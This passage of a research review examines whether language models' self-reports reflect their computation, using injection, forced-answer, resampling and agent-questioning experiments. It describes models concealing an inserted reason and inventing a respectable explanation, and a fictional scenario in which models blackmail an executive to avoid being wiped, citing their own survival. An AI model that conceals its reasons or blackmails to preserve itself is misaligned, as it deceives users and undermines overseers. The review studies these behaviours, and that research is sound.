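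This is strong evidence against the claim that these models recognise tampering with their activations as such. It is weaker evidence against the narrower claim that a report can depend on the earlier activations as well as on the text. Singh and colleagues accept that injection tests establish the narrower claim by design, and they call this dependence privileged access. They also require a second-order representation, meaning an internal state that represents something about another internal state. To show the difference, they describe a rule that reports tampering whenever the activations exceed a certain size, which would be accurate without monitoring anything. If the coding agent writes "I notice a strong pull towards this plan", the sentence could come from the activations or from an insistent prompt, and it would read the same either way.

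Their other criticism concerns studies that don't intervene at all. In one, by Ji-An and colleagues (2025), a model read sentences labelled according to its own activations and learned to predict the labels of new sentences. Singh and colleagues showed that a simple classifier could predict many of these labels from the raw word embeddings, before the model had done any further processing, and that it matched or beat the model. When they changed the labels so that they no longer followed the meaning of the sentences, the model's accuracy dropped almost to that of always guessing the more common label. This means that the model's original success didn't require access to its activations, though it doesn't prove that the model lacks such access, since an arbitrary label may be hard to learn from examples.

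A study of conflicting beliefs had the same weakness. Llama 3 70B was 46 percent accurate at predicting which of three groups its own preference for a known fact fell into. A classifier that saw only the embeddings of two names, such as "France" and "Rome", was 50 percent accurate.

### Reasons a model has in its context and leaves out

The injection tests change activations and keep the text. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) instead changed the model's private reasoning, which the model could read but the user could not. They asked reasoning models for lists, such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century, and inserted a sentence into the reasoning with an instruction to leave out an obvious item. An "extreme" sentence gave hatred for humans as the reason to leave out Einstein, while a "plausible" one said that pseudoscientific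 groups had misused his name. They then asked the models why the item was missing.

The experiment used 50 questions, three models and three conditions, with 100 replies for each combination, or 45,000 in all. The table gives percentages.

| | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3-235B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item listed, nothing inserted | 99.7 | 99.8 | 99.6 |
| Item listed, extreme reason | 26.4 | 8.1 | 7.8 |
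| Item listed, plausible reason | 43.6 | 7.1 | 13.9 |
| Extreme reason disclosed | 5.1 | 17.9 | 1.0 |
| Plausible reason disclosed | 35.3 | 70.9 | 14.2 |

The inserted reasoning clearly changed the answers. The appendix gives a median drop of 58 points for Qwen3-8B with plausible reasons, which is mathematically incompatible with the average drop of 86 in the main results. Either drop would be large.

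On average, the models failed to disclose the extreme reason in 92 percent of replies, while Qwen3-235B failed to do so in 82 percent. With plausible reasons, the average fell to 60 percent. The models often cited the period of a scientist's work or the need for a range of fields instead of the inserted reason.

DeepSeek-R1's failure to disclose the inserted reasons may partly reflect how Hao and colleagues counted. They describe asking the follow-up only when the item was missing, but they report 30,000 follow-ups, one for every reply with an inserted reason. If they did ask every time, DeepSeek-R1 often had to explain an omission it hadn't made. If all its disclosures came from replies that did omit the item, its disclosure rate among those replies would be 63 percent (35.3 / 56.4) with plausible reasons, but still only 7 percent with extreme ones.

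The models may have had access to the reason even when they did not disclose it. In one published conversation, DeepSeek-R1's private reasoning after the follow-up includes the earlier decision to exclude Einstein, a decision not to reveal it, and a plan for a more respectable explanation. The model had re-read the true reason and withheld it, although the system prompt said that the private reasoning was hidden from the user, which may have encouraged concealment. Qwen3-235B disclosed 70.9 percent of plausible reasons and 17.9 percent of extreme ones. Because both kinds of reason appeared in the same place, this difference also suggests that disclosure depended on what the model was willing to say.

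The experiment would be more informative with an extra branch in which the researcher deletes the private reasoning just before the follow-up and leaves the visible list unchanged. Any "disclosure" on this branch would be a guess, and some plausible reasons, such as the health effects of sugar for Coca-Cola, are easy to come up with. The difference between the branches would show how far the explanation depends on the reasoning. In another branch, the researcher could tell the model that the user can see its reasoning.

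Hao and colleagues also found that Qwen3-8B's activations during the follow-up correlated with directions associated with sycophancy, at up to 0.56. They take this as a sign of a systematic pattern. Linking the correlation to concealment would require the same measurement on replies that disclosed the reason, because a polite answer to a user's complaint might produce the correlation either way.

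### Self-reports that predict behaviour

A report can be useful even if the model retrieves nothing from its earlier computation. Singh and colleagues discuss an experiment by Binder and colleagues (2024), in which a trained model predicted its own behaviour better than a second model did with the same information. In another experiment, Plunkett and colleagues (2025) trained models to weigh the features of a choice by random amounts, and the models then reported these weights accurately. The models could not easily have composed these reports from common sense, because the weights were random.

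But neither result requires a record of a particular choice. The weights could be general knowledge about itself that the model stored during training. A model that predicts its own behaviour may be simulating its response to the situation and reporting the result, much as people might imagine standing in a shop to work out what they would buy. Another reader of the transcript can't do this because it would be simulating the wrong model. The coding agent's explanation could therefore help a developer predict its next decision even if the agent made up the explanation after being asked.

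A researcher could measure this by changing a task so that the tests no longer depend on the module, then having a judge predict whether the agent will still repair that module first. In a hypothetical example, the judge is right 60 percent of the time with the transcript alone, 68 percent with an added explanation that another model wrote from the same transcript, and 74 percent with the agent's own explanation instead. Adding any written explanation then raises accuracy by 8 percentage points, and using the agent's own raises it by another 6.

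Asking for the explanation in a new chat that contains exactly the same tokens recreates the agent's earlier state, so it can't show whether the agent needs that state. Quoting the transcript inside a user's message changes the state, but Gemma formed its confidence while reading a quoted answer, so an equally good explanation wouldn't rule out retrieval.

The 6 points in the example could come from retrieval or from simulation. To tell which, the researcher would need two runs in which the agent chose the same plan for different reasons, one because of the tests and the other because of a deadline. The researcher would swap the two runs' activations on the line break after the plan, then ask "why" on a branch of each run. If the agent retrieves its reason from that token, it should now tend to mention the deadline in the run where it chose the plan because of the tests.

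## Questions put in the middle of reasoning or of a long task

In most of the experiments so far, the question came after the model had finished its reply. An experimenter can also ask partway through, since a reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it answers and a coding agent may take dozens of steps to finish a task. The saved state then includes unfinished reasoning, which the model could continue in many ways.

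Suppose a model has written part of its reasoning about a multiple-choice question. Let h be the prompt, r the reasoning so far, c a possible continuation and s a short text that ends the reasoning and demands an answer. An experimenter can measure two different probabilities of an answer y:

forced: P(y | h, r, s)

free: P(y | h, r) = Σ_c P(c | h, r) × P(y | h, r, c)

The experimenter can read the probability of a forced answer directly from the model, but has to sample continuations to estimate how often the model would reach that answer if it kept reasoning. If later steps often uncover a mistake, the model might answer B with a probability of 70 percent when forced but reach B in only 45 percent of continuations. The original run is only one continuation, so its final answer is weak evidence of which answer the model was most likely to reach from that point. Even with 100 continuations,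 the standard error is about 5 percentage points when the answers are evenly split.

### Forcing an answer at each tenth of the reasoning

Ballon, Verbeken and colleagues (2026), in *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, measured forced answers in five open-weight models from the Qwen3 and gpt-oss families. Their procedure has five steps:

1. The model reasons about a question without interruption.
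2. A program cuts the finished reasoning after 10 percent of its tokens, after 20 percent, and so on. It also keeps an empty version and the complete one.
3. On a separate branch for each version, the program presents the question, the partial reasoning and a text that ends the reasoning.
4. It reads the probability of each answer letter as the next token.
5. It discards the branch.

The original run finishes before the program makes the first cut, so the measurement can't affect it. For the Qwen models, the ending text was a sentence in the model's voice about the user's limited time. A version that only closed the reasoning gave similar results, so that sentence probably mattered little.

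| | GPQA Diamond | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Graduate-level science | 14 subject areas |
| Questions | 198 | 12,032 |
| Answer options | 4 | Up to 10 |
| Accuracy with no reasoning | 30.8–42.3% | 40.4–50.4% |
| Accuracy with all the reasoning | 49.0–73.1% | 61.1–79.4% |
| Right without reasoning, wrong with all of it | 7–11% | 4–5% |

The ranges run from the worst to the best model. To check whether the added text helped merely by being long or by looking like reasoning, Ballon and colleagues replaced it with other texts of exactly the same number of tokens:

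| Text in place of the reasoning | Change in accuracy, in points |
|---|---|
| The model's own reasoning | +18.1 to +33.1 |
| Random tokens | −3.9 to +4.2 |
| Reasoning about a different question | −18.4 to +3.0 |
| The model's own reasoning, shuffled | +0.3 to +10.8 |

Length and style therefore explain little of the gain. Reasoning about a different question sometimes did considerable harm, so experimenters can't assume that fluent but irrelevant text is a neutral control.

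The readout failed for one model, Qwen3-8B, whose accuracy fell sharply between 90 and 100 percent of the reasoning. In 27 percent of its traces, the model had used a typesetting command to draw a box around the answer, and after these traces it was biased towards the letter "A". It may have been about to write another box, but the readout allowed only a bare letter. The researchers noticed the problem only because they tracked accuracy at every cut. The probability of tokens other than the answer letters also rose where accuracy fell, and recording it serves the same purpose as Shkolnikov's sum P(F) + P(T).

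### When the reasoning already states the answer

Accuracy rose fastest over the last 40 percent of the reasoning. Some of that rise may occur only because models often state their conclusion before the reasoning ends. If a model has already written "so the answer must be C", forcing it to answer mainly shows that it can repeat itself. None of the length controls rules out this explanation.

Shkolnikov encountered this problem, called answer leakage, in another version of his trading-agent experiment. In one condition, the prompt told the agent to keep its gains and that naming a non-public source would forfeit them. A second condition also told it to present the trade as the result of public analysis. When the models answered directly, adding this strategy raised the share of concealing answers by about 48 percentage points for Gemma and 24 for Qwen.

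Shkolnikov next let the models reason before answering. The program told the model what question was coming, instructed it to withhold its answer, and let it write up to 768 tokens. It then asked the question in a new branch containing that reasoning and scored "Yes" and "No" as before. But about 87 percent of the reasoning texts had already stated the answer, so he cut each text just before the first sentence that committed to an answer and scored it again. The difference between the conditions was then about 36 points for Gemma and 29 for Qwen.

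The strategy's effect clearly doesn't depend on leakage alone, but the size of the effect is less certain because the cuts may fall at different places in the two conditions. A model that has read the strategy might state its answer in the first sentence, leaving almost no reasoning, while a model without it might deliberate for several paragraphs. The truncated comparison would then be partly between short and long reasoning. Reporting the remaining lengths, or cutting matched texts to the same length, would help. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* discloses that Shkolnikov did not preregister this experiment and had to correct the formatting of the reasoning before scoring it again.

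### Comparing forced answers with a probe and an outside reader

Another way to deal with leakage is to measure when the text gives the answer away. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, did this with DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. At successive points in the reasoning, they used three methods to predict the answer that the run eventually gave:

- They forced an answer by closing the reasoning and starting a structured reply that only needed a letter.
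- They trained a probe that combined activations from all the tokens so far.
- They showed the question and the partial reasoning to another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and told it to infer the answer from the text without solving the problem. It could reply "N/A" if the text showed no leaning.

On MMLU-Redux, a set of mostly recall questions, the probe and the forced answers predicted the final answer well from the start, and the outside reader caught up later. On GPQA Diamond, all three began near chance and improved together. To summarise this, Boppana and colleagues averaged the difference between the slopes of the accuracy curves, where zero means that the reader gains accuracy as fast as the other method:

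| | Probe vs. reader | Forced answer vs. reader |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU-Redux | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS, MMLU-Redux | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS, GPQA Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

They call reasoning "performative" when the model keeps writing as if undecided although its answer can already be decoded. Most of them work at the AI company Goodfire, whose summary, *Reasoning Theater*, adds that the term isn't meant to imply deception.

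The gap on easy questions is partly built into the methods. A model forced to answer a recall question before any reasoning will often be right. The outside reader has no reasoning text at that point and is told not to solve the problem, so it can hardly predict anything. The early gap therefore shows that the model can answer without reasoning and that the text hasn't named an answer yet, but not that the model had settled on one.

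### Whether the answer existed before the demand

The probe provides some evidence that it did, because reading a probe adds no text. In 215 of 522 MMLU-Redux runs from DeepSeek-R1, the probe gave the eventual answer a probability of at least 90 percent from the start of the reasoning to the end. Stopping each run once the probe reached 95 percent for some answer saved 68 percent of the tokens and kept 97 percent of the original accuracy. On these questions, later reasoning rarely affected whether the answer was right.

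But a probe trained to predict the final answer may be picking up features of the question that make an answer likely, even if the model hasn't reached an answer yet. Boppana and colleagues trained a second probe on random labels to try to show that the first wasn't solving the task itself, and the second scored about as well as guessing. A probe trained on random labels would do badly on new questions however much computation it could perform, so this control doesn't show whether the first probe was solving the task.

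Other results suggest that demanding an answer can create one the model did not yet have. In the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, the accuracy of forced answers fell in the second half of the reasoning, while the probe's did not. The researchers suggest that the model may rely too heavily on whatever it is working through at that moment and give an answer that is only plausible. If the model is interrupted while considering option C, it may answer C even though it would have rejected C two sentences later.

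Ballon and colleagues compared forced and free answers from the same partial reasoning, although that reasoning came from another model. They selected partial traces after which the first model's forced answer was wrong, and gave them to a second, usually stronger, model. It either answered at once or continued reasoning first. These are the results on GPQA Diamond:

| Second model's answer | After 20% of the reasoning | After 80% |
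|---|---|---|
| Correct, answering at once | 20.8–34.1% | 16.4–24.6% |
| Correct, after continuing | 42.9–68.1% | 25.5–50.3% |
| Repeats the first model's error, answering at once | 27.5–50.7% | 50.2–66.1% |
| Repeats the error, after continuing | 15.3–33.2% | 30.1–56.8% |

When the models were forced to answer after 80 percent of a misleading trace, they did no better than random guessing, which would be correct 25 percent of the time. The same models recovered much more often if they could continue reasoning. A forced answer can therefore be a poor guide to the model's final answer. The gap between forced and final answers might be smaller for a model's own reasoning, and it could be larger or smaller for traces that hadn't led to an error.

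The definition of a prior commitment from the guessing games suggests a stricter test. Before any reasoning, all runs on the same question share one state, so a forced answer can show only a general tendency. Partway through, the runs differ, so a researcher could take many partial traces for one question, then force an answer and sample free continuations from each. If the traces that give B when forced also lead to B more often than the others, the forced answer reflects something specific to the run. Leaving out traces in which a reader can already see an answer would reduce leakage. Even then, the result would show only that the partial reasoning makes B more likely, not that the model had already chosen B, since it might still work out the letter after the demand.

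### Resampling the reasoning

A researcher can test whether a stated reason affects a decision by removing that reason from the model's reasoning and seeing what the model does next. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) uses this method in a fictional scenario where a model managing a company's email learns that an executive named Kyle is about to wipe it and that he is having an affair. For each of four reasoning models, the researchers collected 20 traces that ended in blackmail, then generated 100 continuations from each sentence.

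They compared what happened when a sentence was present with what happened when the model wrote something different in its place. Both sides use fresh continuations, so regression to the mean is less of a problem than it would be if they had compared the new runs with the original blackmail. Their measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, where p is the distribution of outcomes with the sentence and p′ the distribution without it:

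D = Σ p′(outcome) × ln [p′(outcome) / p(outcome)]

Removing a sentence once may not remove the idea, because the model can return to it later. The researchers therefore kept resampling until the idea stayed out of the trace, and counted the rounds. Statements about self-preservation, such as that the model's survival takes precedence over ethics, disappeared after about one to four rounds, sooner than any other kind of sentence. Removing them had little effect on the outcome, a divergence of about 0.001 to 0.003, which is a shift of about two to four percentage points for a decision split evenly between two outcomes. Removing sentences that laid out a plan had a larger effect.

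If someone asked one of these models why it had blackmailed Kyle, the answer "to survive" would fit its written reasoning but seems to describe little of what drove the decision. Macar and colleagues caution that this isn't definitive, since a motive could affect the model's internal state without depending on any particular sentence.

They also tested inserted sentences that might discourage the harmful act, for example by expressing doubt or raising an ethical concern. They wrote some of these by hand or took them from other traces. For the rest, they sampled many sentences from the model at the point of insertion and kept those with the intended meaning. They call these sampled sentences "on-policy" because the model could plausibly have written them there. The table shows what happened in the text near the insertion, with results for blackmail before the slash and for a whistleblowing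 scenario after it.

| Inserted sentence | No effect (%) | Change of plan (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled at that point | 11.4 / 7.1 | 67.4 / 87.4 |
| Written by hand | 24.5 / 14.0 | 64.7 / 78.5 |
| From another model | 26.1 / 25.7 | 64.2 / 70.5 |
| From the same model in another context | 27.6 / 17.8 | 62.0 / 77.8 |

Handwritten sentences had no effect about twice as often as sampled ones. They differed less in immediate changes of plan, especially for blackmail. But most handwritten and borrowed sentences had almost no effect on the final decision, while some kinds of sampled sentences eliminated the blackmail or whistleblowing.

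How well an inserted sentence fits the preceding text seems to matter more than who wrote it, because sentences the same model wrote in another context did no better than handwritten ones. A generic expression of doubt in the middle of a detailed plan reads like an interruption, and the model tends to ignore it or quickly override it. Some of the sampled sentences' advantage may also come from better content, since they may have been more specific than the handwritten ones. The researchers selected them by an automatic measure of similarity in meaning, which can't guarantee that a sampled sentence and a handwritten one make the same point.

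An experimenter who gives the coding agent a handwritten explanation could underestimate the answer effect for the same reason, so sampling explanations from the saved state is safer.

Macar and colleagues also used resampling to study how a hint affects a model's reasoning. They told a 14-billion-parameter model that a professor favoured a wrong answer. For each of 40 questions, they picked one reasoning trace in which the model gave that answer without mentioning the hint. They then copied longer and longer parts of the trace into a prompt without the hint and sampled 100 continuations each time. The hinted answer usually became more common gradually, with no single decisive sentence. They conclude that the hint subtly biased many reasoning steps.

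That interpretation is plausible, but they chose traces that ended in the hinted answer. The opening part of any trace that ends in B is likely to favour B, with or without a hint. They needed a control set of traces that reached the same wrong answer without the hint. If those raised the rate of B just as much, the rise would reflect how reasoning generally leads to an answer.

Resampling also takes a lot of compute. A trace of 80 sentences, with 100 continuations from each sentence, takes 8,000 runs. In a separate experiment on job applications, Macar and colleagues generated 500 traces for each version of a résumé, continued each trace only once from every sentence, and averaged over groups of similar sentences. This works well for learning what kinds of reasons matter across many runs, but it can't measure the effect of one sentence in one run.

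### Asking on a copy or in the run itself

The same choice arises when an agent is partway through a long task. An experimenter can ask a question in a copy of the history and discard the reply, or ask it in the run itself and let the agent continue with the exchange in its context.

*Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) uses copies to study agents that search for information. At every decision point of a recorded run, the experimenters ask on one branch how useful the latest result was, and on another how likely the agent is to continue or to answer now. They write nothing back into the run. The question about continuing offers no action and doesn't mention how many steps remain, so it gives the agent little new information. On further branches, they tell the agent to finish immediately, which it does at 89 to 98 percent of decision points. They then check whether its answer is right.

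The agents rarely stopped searching when they judged the evidence useless. Their written judgements were never added to the run, so the agents could not act on them. An agent might search less if it first had to write "this result was useless" in its own history, and only a question asked during the run could test that. The question asked outside the run may also have produced judgements that the agents would not otherwise have made.

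*Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?* (2025) instead uses the interruption as the treatment and measures the model's response to it. The experimenters interrupt a model while it is reasoning, sometimes by ending the reasoning and demanding an answer, and sometimes with a request such as "Please answer faster", after which the model can continue. The text that ends the reasoning can be the same as in a forced-answer experiment, although its purpose is different.

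*Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* (2026) asks a model about a single action in a recorded run, such as whether it made useful progress towards the goal. The wording of the question stays the same, but the model sees either the run up to and including the action's immediate observation, or the later events as well. This separates a judgement the agent could have made at the time from hindsight. An agent questioned at the end of a task always has the later events in its context, so the outcome may influence its account of an early choice.

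*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) asks agents to estimate their chance of success after 25, 50 and 75 percent of their steps. The total number of steps is normally known only after a run ends, so the questions probably go to copies of recorded runs. If the replies stayed in the context, the agent would see its first estimate when making the second, and the estimates could look steady because it was repeating itself. After the task, the experimenters show an agent a patch written by another agent and ask whether it works. This tests the agent's judgement of the patch and can't affect the run that produced it.

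The table adds some of the experiments from earlier sections.

| Experiment | When the question comes | Copy or run |
|---|---|---|
| Ballon and colleagues | At each tenth of the reasoning | Copy |
| Boppana and colleagues | Throughout the reasoning | Copy |
| *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* | At every decision point | Copy |
| *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* | About one action in a recorded run | Copy |
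| Martorell and Bianchi | After every reply | Copy |
| Luo and colleagues | After every turn of a game | Copy |
| *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* | At three points in a task | Probably copy |
| *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?* | During the reasoning | Run |
| Hao and colleagues | After the model gives its list | Run, which ends with the explanation |

Most of these experiments use copies so that the measurement doesn't affect the task, which means they can't show what asking does to the task. Hao and colleagues asked their follow-up question in the conversation itself, but their experiment can't show this either because they measured no later behaviour.

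A researcher can do both from one saved state. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) defines the value of a history, V(h), as the probability that the agent succeeds when it resumes from h with its remaining budget of steps. The effect of asking on success is then

V(h, question, reply) − V(h)

Suppose an agent halfway through a task succeeds in 55 percent of branches where it is asked nothing, but estimates its chances at 80 percent when asked on a copy, so it is overconfident by 25 points. Suppose also that it succeeds in 61 percent of branches where the question and reply stay in the context, perhaps because the question prompts it to run the tests again. Asking has raised its success rate by 6 points. A researcher who asked only in the run would compare 80 with 61 percent and put the overconfidence at 19 points. Using only copies would give the correct 25 points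 but miss the improvement. The exchange must not use up any of the agent's steps, or the comparison will also include the effect of having fewer steps left.

When a monitoring program asks repeatedly, each question can also affect later answers. To measure this, the researcher can ask at step 10, keep the exchange in one set of branches, discard it in another, and continue both to step 20. Asking again on copies of both sets would show whether the first question changed the second report. The agents may have worked differently after the first question, so a difference between the reports could reflect a change in their chance of success or in how they describe it. Resuming both sets from step 20 and counting how often they succeed would help distinguish the two.
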